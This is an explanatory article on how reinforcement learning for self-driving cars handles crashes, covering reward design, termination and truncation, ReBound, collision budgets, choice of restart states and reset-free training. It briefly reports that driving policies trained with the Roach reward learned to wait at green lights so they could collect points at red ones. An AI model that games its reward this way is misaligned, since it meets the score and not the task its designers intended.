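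The researchers counted collisions separately, adding 1 for every time step with a collision. Policies trained on recorded traffic reached their destination in 60% of test scenarios and averaged 3.65 on this count. Training in denser, generated traffic lowered the count to 2.14 with about the same success rate. We would expect counts this high if crashing carried only a small penalty, but the study didn't test a version in which a crash ended the episode.

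### Crash rates that published rewards would accept

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such flaws in 19 published studies of reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the return in two simple cases, one where the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one where it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

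To compare all nine, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a policy could crash before staying parked became the better option. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

with G standing for the return of each kind of trip. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip returns 20, a trip that ends in a crash halfway returns −80, and staying parked returns 0. The two sides are equal at p = 0.8, or four successful trips for every crash. Those trips cover 40 kilometres and the failed one covers 5, so this reward favours driving for any policy that averages more than 45 kilometres between crashes.

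The researchers compared these distances with crash rates for American drivers. None of the nine rewards set a stricter safety standard than the crash rate they estimated for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would have scored higher by driving than by not driving. The estimate for the teenager is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a study of a racing game, where a real-world standard doesn't apply, but the gap is so large that neither point makes much difference.

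The test evaluates the reward, however, not the policies trained with it. Under most of these rewards, a policy that can drive without crashing earns more than one that crashes, so training may produce a policy that crashes far less often than the break-even rate. The accepted crash rate matters most when every way forward carries some risk. At a closed lane with fast oncoming traffic, for example, a lenient reward can make it worthwhile for the policy to enter a dangerous gap in the traffic.

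Moving the break-even point to a realistic crash rate would take an extremely large crash penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, which in the example above means about 80,000 successful trips per crash. To break even at that rate, a failed trip would need a return of around −1.6 million. An untrained policy crashes on most trips, so with this penalty it would soon learn to stay parked and might never learn to drive.

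Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest either starting training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. They argue that the true reward describes the task, so it shouldn't depend on how good the current policy is.

They also found that at least 13 of the 19 studies rewarded particular habits, such as staying in the centre of the lane or steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which further reduces the reward for passing a blocked lane, since passing requires at least one lane change. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Only one of the ten closely examined papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and step length, all of which a reader needs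 to work out how a crash affects the policy's total reward.

### A reward based on route completion

*CaRL* takes a different approach and makes lost future reward the main cost of a crash. The reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T,

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the policy obeys a particular rule and less than 1 if it breaks it. These factors cover lesser offences, such as speeding, that a driver may need to commit to avoid a collision. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode. T is an extra penalty on the last step, 1 point for a collision or running a red light and 0 for everything else.

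A whole route is worth 100 points. Without discounting, a policy that crashes after 40% of the route misses the remaining 60 points and gets a 1-point penalty, losing 61 in total. After 95% of the route, a crash loses only 6 points. The penalty is small so that a policy early in training, which crashes often, still gains by setting off. Waiting at a barricade carries no penalty and only delays later rewards, so the policy has no reason to ram it.

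This reward would fail the first test that Knox and colleagues applied, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points while a parked car earns 0. Yet the policy trained with this reward crashed much less than earlier policies, which shows that the test can't predict a trained policy's behaviour.

The reward was designed to replace more complicated ones, such as the reward for Roach, a privileged planner also trained with PPO. Roach's reward compares the car's speed, position and direction with values from hand-written rules. At a red light the correct speed is zero, so a stationary car earns points at every step. Some policies learned to stay put when the light turned green and collect more points when it turned red again. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly. Waiting at a green light earns nothing when route completion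 is the only source of reward.

Simulations in nuPlan training always last 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route earlier. Once the route was finished, crashing barely reduced the policy's reward, so the researchers added a small bonus for every further moment without a major infraction.

The simple reward gives less guidance, and its success depended on how much data PPO used for each update. The figures below are driving scores on a set of CARLA routes, with the variation between training runs.

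| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At their better settings, the two rewards differ by only four points, which is within the variation between runs. The simple reward's main advantage is that it allows much larger updates, and so more training. Increasing the training from 10 million samples to 300 million raised the driving score from 31 to 64. The final policy's vehicle collision rate was 0.36, compared with 2.42 for Roach, but that difference also reflects the extra training.

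### The termination flag and time limits

In the value update, a single number, the termination flag d, determines whether future reward counts. The target for each estimate is

r + γ × (1 − d) × V(next state),

where V is the current value estimate. The flag is 0 during normal driving and 1 after a termination, which leaves only the last reward. For the crash at the barricade, the target is simply −10.

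Setting the flag d to 1 at a time limit can make good driving look like a failure. If a car earns 1 point per step and could continue indefinitely, its value with γ = 0.99 is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If a time limit interrupts the drive and the program sets d to 1, the target for the last step is 1. Setting d to 0 gives the correct target, 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this mistake affects learning. A policy that can't observe the time receives a high target for a situation on one occasion and a low target on another, so its estimate settles in between. The problem can grow as the policy improves, because a better policy reaches the time limit more often.

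They propose treating such time limits as truncations, and tested this with PPO on a simulated one-legged robot. Although its training episodes lasted only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The method needs a reasonable value estimate for the state where the episode stops, so training has to include enough varied starting states.

Some tasks have a real deadline, after which the policy can earn no more reward. For these tasks, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the policy's observations. One of their examples is a car in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a crash. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit, so a crash carries no penalty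 beyond the lost chance of getting there.

When the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and queuing 50%. With two steps left, the car can queue first and overtake only if that fails, which succeeds with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Overtaking on both steps gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%. Queuing first, the safer choice, is therefore better when there is time to recover from a delay. The policy that could observe the remaining time learned to adapt in this way, while the standard policy learned a fixed mix of queuing and overtaking for each position.

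In most tests, a road car's task has no deadline, so reaching a time limit should count as a truncation. Remonda, Krebs and colleagues (2021) followed this rule in a racing simulator in *Formula RL*. They counted no future reward when the car left the track, moved backwards or made too little progress, but still counted it when the car reached the maximum number of steps.

Ending episodes for slow progress is reasonable in racing but risky when training a policy to handle hazards. In *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016) ended some training episodes when the car's speed dropped to 5 kilometres per hour, to discourage slow driving. On a fully closed road, that rule would count stopping and waiting as a failure, even though it is the correct response.

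### ReBound and the hidden collision penalty

A small robot car that bumps into a wall can reverse, drive on and earn more reward. Treating the crash as a termination wrongly assumes that no more reward can follow. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) studied this case in *ReBound*, using a one-tenth-scale racing car that trains without human help. A learned policy drives until the car hits something, then a separate, hand-designed controller frees the car and returns control to the policy.

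Suppose the car collides on the current step and receives reward r, including any stated penalty. Recovery takes τ steps and earns nothing, and the return from then on is G. The full return is

r + γ^(1+τ) × G.

If the episode ends at the collision, the collision's value is only r. Honda and colleagues call the missing term, γ^(1+τ) × G, the hidden collision penalty, because leaving it out lowers the value of a collision without changing the reward. Their method, ReBound, includes this term by treating the collision and the recovery as one long step and discounting the later value according to how long that step took.

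Not all of the loss under termination is unjustified, since recovery does take time. A collision with instant recovery would return r + γ × G. Compared with that, termination loses γ × G, while ReBound loses (1 − γ^τ) × γ × G. With γ = 0.99, G = 20 and 38 recovery steps, the losses are

termination: 0.99 × 20 = 19.8

ReBound: (1 − 0.99³⁸) × 19.8 ≈ 6.3.

The car loses 6.3 points to the delay and the other 13.5 to the hidden penalty. Faster recovery makes the hidden penalty larger. If the car needed only 10 steps to recover, it would lose 1.9 points to the delay and 17.9 to the hidden penalty.

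The study also tested a time-out variant, which counts rewards after recovery but discounts them by only one step, as if recovery took no time. The stated penalty was proportional to speed and came to 3 points at 3 metres per second. With this penalty, the three methods assign very different values to the same collision.

| Treatment of the collision | Stated penalty | Future reward lost | Total cost |
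|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 3 | 19.8 | 22.8 |
| ReBound | 3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Time-out variant | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Honda and colleagues compared the methods on three simulated courses, one copied from their laboratory track and two scaled down from real racing circuits. They used TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans a few steps ahead with a learned model and uses a value function to estimate the rewards after that. They trained each method five times per course with different random seeds and ran each policy from ten starting positions. A run ended after 500 steps or at the first collision. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

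| Method | LabTrack-Sim | MoscowRaceway | Oschersleben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 70% | 87% | 73% |
| Time-out variant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ReBound | 3% | 30% | 33% |
| ReBound without reward centring | 50% | 97% | 93% |
| Termination with reward centring | 23% | 73% | 63% |

The full ReBound method includes reward centring, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from the reward at each step. This keeps the values from growing so large that the differences between good and bad actions become hard to learn. The full method had the fewest collisions of the learned policies on every course. It also earned the highest returns, so it didn't avoid collisions merely by driving very slowly.

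### Why a larger penalty did not mean fewer crashes

Policies trained with termination crashed far more often than those trained with ReBound, although there were two reasons to expect them to be more careful. By the calculation above, termination penalizes a collision more than twice as heavily as ReBound does. Termination also matches the test, in which the first collision ended the run.

Honda and colleagues suggest that the value under termination is too hard to learn. They calculated the correct values for both methods from the same set of drives on the laboratory track. The value under termination dropped from about 26 far from any collision to almost zero just before one, while the value under ReBound dropped by only about a third. The network trained with termination smoothed out the steep drop, so its estimates were least accurate close to the wall. A large penalty can't guide the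 policy if the value function doesn't show where the penalty begins. The network trained with ReBound followed its gentler curve more closely.

This can only be part of the explanation. ReBound without reward centring has the same gentler target, but it crashed more often than termination on both racing circuits. Termination with centring crashed less often than plain termination on all three courses, even though subtracting the average reward should remove much of the future reward lost in a crash and so weaken the incentive to avoid one. On the laboratory track, it achieved this by driving at only 0.59 metres per second. The results therefore support combining the two changes more than correcting only the effect of a collision on return.

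A further experiment shows that networks also smooth ReBound's target. The researchers varied the recovery time in the recorded drives and trained small networks on the altered data, without reward centring. After a 640-step recovery, almost none of the later value should remain, since 0.99⁶⁴⁰ is about 0.002, but the network still retained 31% of it. It had learned that slower recovery reduces the value more, but it greatly underestimated the reduction.

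The time-out variant's failure fits Honda and colleagues' explanation that lightly penalised collisions lead to reckless driving. But they don't mention using reward centring with this variant, so it is fairer to compare it with ReBound without centring, which crashed in 97% and 93% of runs on the racing circuits. Only the results on the laboratory track, where the time-out variant crashed in 100% of runs and ReBound without centring in 50%, clearly suggest that ignoring recovery time did harm.

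With SAC, adding ReBound raised the average return from 7.1 to 14.1 on the laboratory track and from 177.4 to 185.6 on MoscowRaceway, but lowered it from 256.5 to 186.8 on Oschersleben. SAC's return without ReBound on Oschersleben was higher than any TD-MPC2 result there, including the 220.7 with ReBound. Honda and colleagues note that SAC adjusts its policy directly from the value function, while TD-MPC2 uses that function only to evaluate the end of a short plan, but they leave the cause of the difference to later work.

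They also trained the physical car on their laboratory track, once with ReBound and once with termination. When the recovery controller was allowed to free the car after collisions, the ReBound policy averaged 2.0 metres per second and the termination policy averaged 1.36. A single training run of each is weak evidence, but the difference in return was large, 68 compared with 4.

ReBound assumes that the car can recover from every collision, which is true of a small car on a track lined with soft hoses but not of a road car that hits a pedestrian. If engineers used ReBound to train a road car in simulation, they would have to make the collision penalty reflect the harm, because the method removes most of the deterrent that comes from ending the episode after a crash.

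### Postponing the reset

A program can also mark a crash as a termination without resetting the vehicle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* with mobile robots learning to drive to a goal between obstacles. In ordinary training, a robot that hits something in a narrow passage immediately starts again elsewhere and gets no second attempt at it. Wang and colleagues allowed a limited number of collisions per episode and reset the robot only when it had used them up.

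Every collision still subtracted 10 points and removed all future reward from the value target, so the penalty for a crash stayed the same, but the experience the robot collected changed. The researchers also left out the first step after a collision unless that step caused another. Otherwise, the robot might have learned to value the position it ended up in after a crash, even though a crash ended the run in the tests.

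The four ways of handling an interruption differ in these two respects:

| Method | Does the value target include later reward? | Does the vehicle get a new starting state? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crash | no | yes |
| Time limit treated as a truncation | yes | yes |
| Collision budget | no | only when the budget runs out |
| ReBound | yes, discounted for recovery time | no, it drives on from where it recovered |

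The main comparison used SAC, ten random seeds and 50 navigation tasks. A budget of two collisions raised the success rate from 0.93 to 0.96 on the training map and from 0.74 to 0.80 on an unfamiliar one. The gain in learning speed was larger, with the robots that had the budget reaching success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% at least 36.7% sooner than those that restarted after every collision. Training stopped at 50,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining difference would have disappeared with more training.

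A budget of 50 produced a lower success rate than the ordinary method throughout training. A robot stuck against an obstacle tends to repeat the same action, so it fills its training data with nearly identical collisions. Wang and colleagues tested a filter that discarded a collision if the robot's heading had barely changed, which removed about 94% of the collisions with a budget of 50. The filter made the choice of budget less important, but it hardly raised the best success rate.

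El Sallab and colleagues reported a related effect in 2016. Their simulated car learned to complete laps fastest when neither leaving the track nor getting stuck ended the episode, and slowest when both did. They based this on a single graph and did not report repeated training runs. They also described learning speed by the number of episodes, and episodes contain more driving when fewer events end them, so part of the advantage may be extra practice.

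Honda and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' scheme, without any resets to a new start, is the same as the termination method in Honda's comparison. That method and the budget of 50 both did poorly, which suggests that postponing the reset helps only up to a point. However, the two studies used different vehicles and tasks. The robots drove at no more than 0.5 metres per second among mostly stationary obstacles, and the ReBound car was alone on its track. Neither study tested a full-size car or a collision with another moving vehicle.

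## Where training restarts after a crash

After a crash ends an episode, the program has to place the vehicle for the next one. ReBound and the collision budget leave it close to the crash site, but most training moves it to a new starting state. The rule for choosing that state largely determines which situations the policy practises.

Episodes usually begin at the start of a route or at a random point in ordinary traffic. The policy then meets hazards only as often as the traffic produces them, and it has to get through the early ones to practise the later ones. If a route has ten hazards and the policy has a 50% chance of getting through each, it reaches the tenth in only about 0.2% of episodes (0.5⁹).

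Restarting near the hazard increases the share of training steps spent on it. For example, if an ordinary episode lasts 400 steps and one in 1,000 contains a closed lane that takes 40 steps to deal with, the closed lane makes up 0.01% of the training steps. If half of all episodes instead start just before a closed lane and end 40 steps later in a crash, the share rises to 40/440, or about 9%. Once the policy learns to get past the closed lane, those episodes also run for 400 steps, and the share falls to about 5%.

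The rule also changes what the policy optimises. With half the episodes starting before a hazard, training maximises

0.5 × (return from usual starts) + 0.5 × (return from hazard starts).

A change that gains 5 points from hazard starts and loses 3 from usual starts looks worthwhile here, but it would be a poor choice on a road where such hazards occur once in 10,000 trips, unless the reward greatly understates the harm of a crash.

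The table compares four choices of restart state.

| Restart state | What the policy practises | What the method needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual start | ordinary driving, with hazards at their usual rate | an ordinary reset | very little practice with rare hazards |
| Saved state shortly before a crash | the last moments before its own crashes | a simulator that can restore the state | the crash may already be unavoidable |
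| State selected by estimated regret | situations where it falls furthest short of what is possible | restored states and many test runs | the estimate may be wrong |
| State the vehicle reaches itself | situations from which something can drive it back | a controller for the return trip | no practice beyond the point of rescue |

### The theory of returning to visited states

Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse what a learner gains if it can start an episode from any state it has already visited. They call this local simulator access. The learner uses this access only during training.

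One benefit of returning to the same moment repeatedly is that the learner can average out luck. Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out in front of an oncoming car that gives way half the time. The next state is worth 100 if the car gives way and 0 if it doesn't, so the correct value of pulling out is 50. A learner that already has this value will still measure an error of 50 from a single outcome, or 2,500 when squared, so it can't tell bad luck from a bad estimate. If it returns to the moment 100 times and averages the outcomes, the average will typically be within about 5 of the correct value, and the squared error drops to around 25.

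Mhammedi and colleagues build an algorithm called SimGolf on this idea and prove that it needs a manageable number of episodes under two conditions. The first is that the set of value functions the learner can represent includes the correct one for the best policy. The second, called coverability, limits how many different places policies can lead to. There must be some distribution μ over states and actions such that, for every policy π,

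(how often π visits a state and action) ≤ C × μ(state, action).

The number of episodes then grows no faster than a polynomial in C and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best possible return. Earlier algorithms without restarts needed much stronger assumptions about what the learner can represent.

SimGolf needs too much computing to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is more efficient but requires a stricter form of coverability and further conditions on the value functions. Neither result implies that restarting before crashes is the right choice. Mhammedi and colleagues say that choosing which states to restart from is perhaps the greatest difficulty, because the learner has to explore to find out which states are informative but can't explore efficiently until it knows.

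The results also assume that the simulator restores the full state, meaning everything that affects what happens next. In a traffic scene, this includes the speed of every vehicle, the phase of the traffic lights and what the other drivers were about to do. The simulator has to draw new random events after each reset, since 100 identical repetitions would provide only one outcome.

### A student test of pre-crash restarts

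A student class project tried restarting training from points before crashes in CARLA, using PPO. The privileged policy received a 128 by 128 picture of the scene from above, with colours marking the road, lanes, route, vehicles and traffic lights, along with a few numbers such as its speed and distance from the lane centre. It controlled steering and acceleration in one CARLA town with 40 other vehicles.

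The students first trained a base policy from the usual starts for 524,288 steps. They then trained two versions of it for another 16,384 steps each. One version kept the usual starts. The other had a 50% chance of beginning each episode from a saved scene, recorded a set time before an earlier crash, with the ego vehicle turned slightly to vary the scene. New crashes added scenes to the collection during training. The students repeated this further training with three random seeds, always from the same base policy.

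The students compared total reward per episode in two tests. In the first, each policy drove 30 ordinary episodes. In the second, it started from ten pre-crash scenes that they had collected separately by running the base policy, so neither version had trained on them. The restarts appeared to lower the reward in both tests, although results varied widely between seeds. The students had expected an improvement, at least on the crash scenes.

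They suggest that the network may have lost some of its ability to learn after the long first phase, and propose mixing in crash scenes earlier. The short second phase could also be responsible. Its 16,384 steps amount to only 16 episodes at the maximum length of 1,024 steps, or somewhat more if many ended early. The base policy had also trained for only half a million steps, while CaRL, which also used PPO in CARLA, was still far from its final score after 10 million samples. A policy with so little training may still be crashing because it lacks basic skills, not because it has met the rare hazards that restarts are meant to target.

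Another problem is that the score was total reward, not the number of crashes. The reward added points for speed and subtracted them for collisions, sharp steering and leaving the lane. A policy that stops in front of an obstacle gets no points for speed while stopped, so it can score less than one that swerves past, drives on for a minute and then hits something else. The restarts could therefore have reduced both crashes and reward.

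The saved scenes may not have been dangerous either. The project's description lists the position and heading of every vehicle in a saved scene, but not the speed. If the students did not restore the speed another way, a car that had been approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 metres per second would begin the new episode at a standstill 30 metres away, with no collision to avoid. The second test would have the same problem if its ten scenes were stored in the same form.

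The project is weak evidence that pre-crash restarts do harm, because it used only three seeds and one base policy, and because of these doubts about the scenes. It does show that adding such restarts to ordinary PPO training may not help.

### How far back to start

The students used the same interval before the crash throughout a training run. A fixed interval produces easy scenes at low speed and impossible ones at high speed. To avoid hitting a stopped obstacle, a car travelling at speed v that can brake at 8 m/s² has to start braking at least v/(2 × 8) seconds before it would reach the obstacle at that speed. That is 0.9 seconds at 15 m/s and 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. A scene saved 1.5 seconds before impact therefore leaves enough time to brake at the lower speed but not at the higher one.

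Restarting much earlier gives the policy enough time to brake, but it may then avoid the conflict by chance or spend most of the episode on ordinary driving.

*DRARL* tested the choice of restart moment on recordings of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. The researchers recreated two kinds of disengagement in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the ego vehicle's path. In the other, a car overtakes on a narrow two-way road and cuts in sharply. They trained a policy with SAC on no more than about five cases of each kind and tested it on all the recreated cases.

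Their method traces each recording back from the takeover to the first moment when another road user did something unfamiliar. A network trained on the policy's past driving generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the road user's actual position has a predicted probability below 0.01%, the method marks that moment as where the problem began. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy using a randomly chosen moment instead and another by replaying the recordings.

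| Training | Person crossing: collided | Person crossing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recording | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| First unfamiliar behaviour | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the runs where the car neither collided nor passed, it got stuck. This happened in 39% of the crossing cases when training restarted from a random moment, and in 18% when it restarted from the identified moment. The low collision rate in crossing cases with random restarts therefore came largely from the car not moving.

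The researchers also tried restarting from four fixed moments. Restarting at the takeover itself brought almost no improvement, and the earliest moment was not the best. These results support choosing the moment case by case, but they don't isolate the effect of the starting point. That moment also determines when the surrounding traffic switches between replaying the recording and reacting to the ego vehicle, which changes how varied the training is.

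In *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared ways of filling a highway simulator with traffic. Policies learned more from scenarios designed around a particular interaction, such as a car braking ahead or merging from a slip road, than from free-flowing traffic. Training on fewer variations of each scenario led to less safe driving. Training on a collection of saved crashes could have the same effect if the collection repeats the same few moments.

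Zhang and colleagues also describe a related method that needs less computation than a restart because the simulator doesn't have to restore or rerun anything. Starting from a recorded moment, their planner calculates the reward the ego vehicle would have received on a different path if every other vehicle had moved as it originally did. This works for short stretches, but over longer ones the other drivers would have reacted, so the method uses the hypothetical data only to predict near-term reward.

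### Choosing states by regret

Restarting wherever the policy does badly can waste training on situations in which nobody could do well. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, choose states by regret instead, which is the gap between the best achievable result and the current one:

regret(s) = best(s) − current(s).

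Suppose a policy gets through a narrow gap in traffic 30% of the time, and the best possible policy would succeed 35% of the time. At a closed lane, the policy succeeds 60% of the time, and the best would succeed 95% of the time. Regret is the difference between the two rates, so it is 0.05 for the gap and 0.35 for the closed lane. More episodes should therefore start at the closed lane, even though the policy fails more often at the gap. A scene where the crash is already unavoidable has a regret of zero, because the best policy would crash too.

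The RARE method alternates between training and evaluation. During training, it saves states that are new to the policy or where the value estimates are inconsistent. During evaluation, it runs the current policy many times from each saved state to measure its success. The best possible result is unknown, so RARE substitutes the best result recorded so far from any similar state. If there is none, it assumes that perfect success is possible, which leads it to train more from that state.

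One version of RARE uses regret to choose the starting states. The other starts half of its episodes from saved states chosen at random and uses regret to decide which experiences the network learns from most often. Both still give weight to the original starting states so that the policy doesn't forget the actual task. In the first version, that weight is high while the policy does badly from those states and shrinks as the policy improves.

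Gros and colleagues tested RARE on Racetrack, in which a car crosses a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. The car can change its speed by a limited amount at each step, and the attempt sometimes fails at random. On their main example map, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.74 with RARE, 0.65 with Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.5 with a standard DQN, which always began at the start line. Both versions of RARE also did better than the alternatives on the two harder maps in the main comparison, but the methods were about equal on an easy map.

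In a second task, a figure walks through a small grid with a door and randomly moving obstacles. DQN never found the goal, while Go-Explore and RARE did, with RARE succeeding more often. This is consistent with the ten-hazard calculation, since a learner that always begins at the start may never reach the later part of the task.

Another test used a map with narrow passages where even a perfect driver would often crash. When the researchers removed the regret estimate and chose restart states by low success alone, training restarted in those passages too often and the trained policy did worse. They designed the map to bring out this effect, so the result shows how regret can help but not how often it would.

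The reported averages also leave out training runs in which the policy never reached the goal. This could make any method with many failed runs, including DQN, look better than it is.

RARE's success doesn't contradict the student project, because the two differ in nearly every relevant way. RARE trained for 100,000 episodes on Racetrack and selected states by how much the policy could still improve. In Racetrack, a grid position and a speed describe the car's whole state, so a restart doesn't have to restore the intentions of 40 other drivers.

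The evaluations would also be slow in a full driving simulator. Measuring a success rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to about 400 runs. Doing this for all 151 saved states on one of the maps would take up to about 60,000 runs per evaluation, while the policy trains for only 10,000 episodes between evaluations. The runs take little time on a grid, but in CARLA they could take longer than the training itself.

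### Staggered resets in parallel simulators

Restart rules also affect when the policy encounters a situation. PPO typically runs many copies of the simulator at once for a short stretch, updates the policy using the data they produce, then discards the data. If all the copies start together and all episodes have the same length, the copies are always at the same stage of their episodes.

Suppose 1,000 copies start 400-step episodes together, the policy updates every 40 steps, and a barricade always appears between steps 200 and 240. The sixth update then uses only barricade data. The next nine updates include none, so the policy may lose some of what it has just learned before the barricade appears again. Similarly, the early updates cover only the first moments after a reset.

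Staggered resets put the copies at different points in the episode. The program cuts each copy's first episode short, after 40 steps for the first hundred copies, 80 for the next hundred and so on up to 400. From then on, about 100 copies are at the barricade in every update. The total amount of practice is the same, but it is spread evenly across updates. The early cuts count as truncations.

Crashes stagger the copies to some extent because they end episodes at different times. The problem is therefore greatest with fixed-length episodes that rarely end early. It matters less for SAC and DQN, which train on random samples of stored experience, so each update mixes different stages of an episode. Staggering doesn't make a rare hazard more common, so it can complement pre-crash restarts but not replace them.

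### Training without a reset button

On a real road, nobody can restore a saved state. Someone has to drive or push the car back, and a serious crash may end the training. Letting the policy carry on without resets doesn't solve the problem. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) found this in *Leave no Trace*, using a simulated toy in which a cup has to catch a ball on a string. Once the policy had caught the ball, it kept it in the cup and collected the full reward, so it never got enough practice at catching the ball from below.

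Their solution trains two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy learns to return to the start. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's value estimate, Q_reset. If the reset policy earns 1 point for a successful return and nothing otherwise, this estimate is roughly the probability of getting back. The program allows the action only if

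Q_reset(state, action) > Q_min,

where Q_min is a chosen threshold. Otherwise it aborts the attempt and hands over to the reset policy. A person has to step in only if the reset policy fails a set number of times. As it becomes more capable, the program allows the forward policy to go further.

In a small grid with traps, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training but needed half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets and ended up with a higher reward, apparently because it no longer wasted time at the bottom of the cliff. But too much caution can prevent learning. In another grid test, the more cautious ways of combining value estimates failed to solve the task at high thresholds.

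In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) had a safety driver reset a real car by hand between training episodes. The car, a small two-seater Renault, learned to follow a 250-metre private road using a single camera, starting with an untrained policy. The policy earned reward for forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. The driver then moved the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about 10 seconds. The on-board computer needed about 25 seconds to update the policy anyway, so the manual resets added little time.

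The best policy used a second network to compress the camera image, and drove the whole road without an intervention after 11 training episodes, totalling 195.5 metres and 15 minutes. Without that network, the best policy needed one intervention after 35 episodes. A car that drove straight ahead needed 11 interventions, so the task was not trivial, but it was only lane following at low speed.

If another driver wanted to use the road, the safety driver could end the episode and restore the policy to its earlier state. This was sensible, because the interruption was not the policy's fault and would otherwise have counted against it. But it meant the policy got no practice with traffic, from which it might have learned about other cars. Another limit, noted by Kendall and colleagues, is that interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so the training signal gets weaker.

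### Automatic rescue in urban driving tasks

Lee, Kwon and Seo (2024), in *Autonomous Algorithm for Training Autonomous Vehicles with Minimal Human Intervention*, replace the human rescuer with software. Their algorithm ends an episode when the situation looks unfamiliar. It measures familiarity with two networks, one with fixed random weights and another that learns to predict the first network's output in situations the policy has visited. A large prediction error indicates that the policy has seen few situations like the current one.

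After an abort, CARLA's rule-based driver takes the car on to the goal and then back to a starting point. Along the way, the algorithm checks how unfamiliar the rest of the route was. It then chooses the starting point so that the policy should meet some new situations, but not too many.

Lee and colleagues tested this in CARLA on a detour, three kinds of junction without signals, and a roundabout. The policy, trained with SAC, chose between commands such as go, crawl and stop. The table gives the success rate over 100 test episodes, followed by the number of manual resets during training. "Return only" uses the rule-based driver to bring the car back, but omits the early aborts and the choice of starting point.

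| Task | Manual reset after every episode | Leave no Trace | Return only | Full algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 100%, 600 | 100%, 176 | 100%, 109 | 100%, 70 |
| Three-way junction | 86%, 600 | 72%, 398 | 81%, 129 | 85%, 85 |
| Four-way junction | 87%, 600 | 72%, 570 | 84%, 144 | 87%, 104 |
| Five-way junction | 94%, 600 | 74%, 538 | 93%, 75 | 94%, 54 |
| Roundabout | 96%, 500 | 86%, 312 | 92%, 73 | 95%, 47 |

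The full algorithm's success rate was within a percentage point of that achieved by training with a manual reset after every episode, and it needed far fewer resets. In every task, having the rule-based driver return the car accounted for more than 90% of the reduction in resets. Early aborts and the choice of starting point together removed 28% to 36% of the remaining resets. Leave no Trace did worse because its reset policy had to learn every manoeuvre on the way back, and Lee and colleagues observed that it couldn't learn them all at once.

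A manual reset in this experiment could follow a collision, a failure to reach the goal or a failed return, so the reset totals don't show how many collisions the aborts prevented. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A harmless but unusual vehicle could trigger an abort, and tailgating might not trigger one if the policy has often tailgated before. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that aborting in unfamiliar states can delay exploration.

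### What a rescued policy does not practise

If a rescuer always takes over when the time to collision falls to 2 seconds, the policy never acts in the last 2 seconds before a collision. It therefore gets no practice at emergency braking or at choosing between braking and swerving. The network still outputs an action and a value for these moments, but both are extrapolated from other situations.

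What the policy learns then depends heavily on how the learning rule treats the takeover. In the earlier example, the car earns 1 point per step, and an open road has a value of 100 with γ = 0.99. If the takeover counts as a termination, the target for the last step is 1, and the policy learns to avoid situations that lead to a rescue. If it counts as a truncation, the target is 1 + 0.99 × V(next state). The policy has never driven on from that next state, so no later reward corrects its value. If the network assigns it 100, as it would an open road, heading for a stopped car gets the same target as driving on a clear road.

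Termination is therefore safer when the rescuer responds to danger, but it teaches the policy the rescuer's limits, which may differ from the car's. If a nervous safety driver takes over at 4 seconds, the policy learns to avoid gaps it could safely use, and it might never set off at a closed lane with oncoming traffic. When the rescuer responds to unfamiliar situations, as in the algorithm by Lee and colleagues, termination would also discourage the policy from exploring new situations that are harmless.

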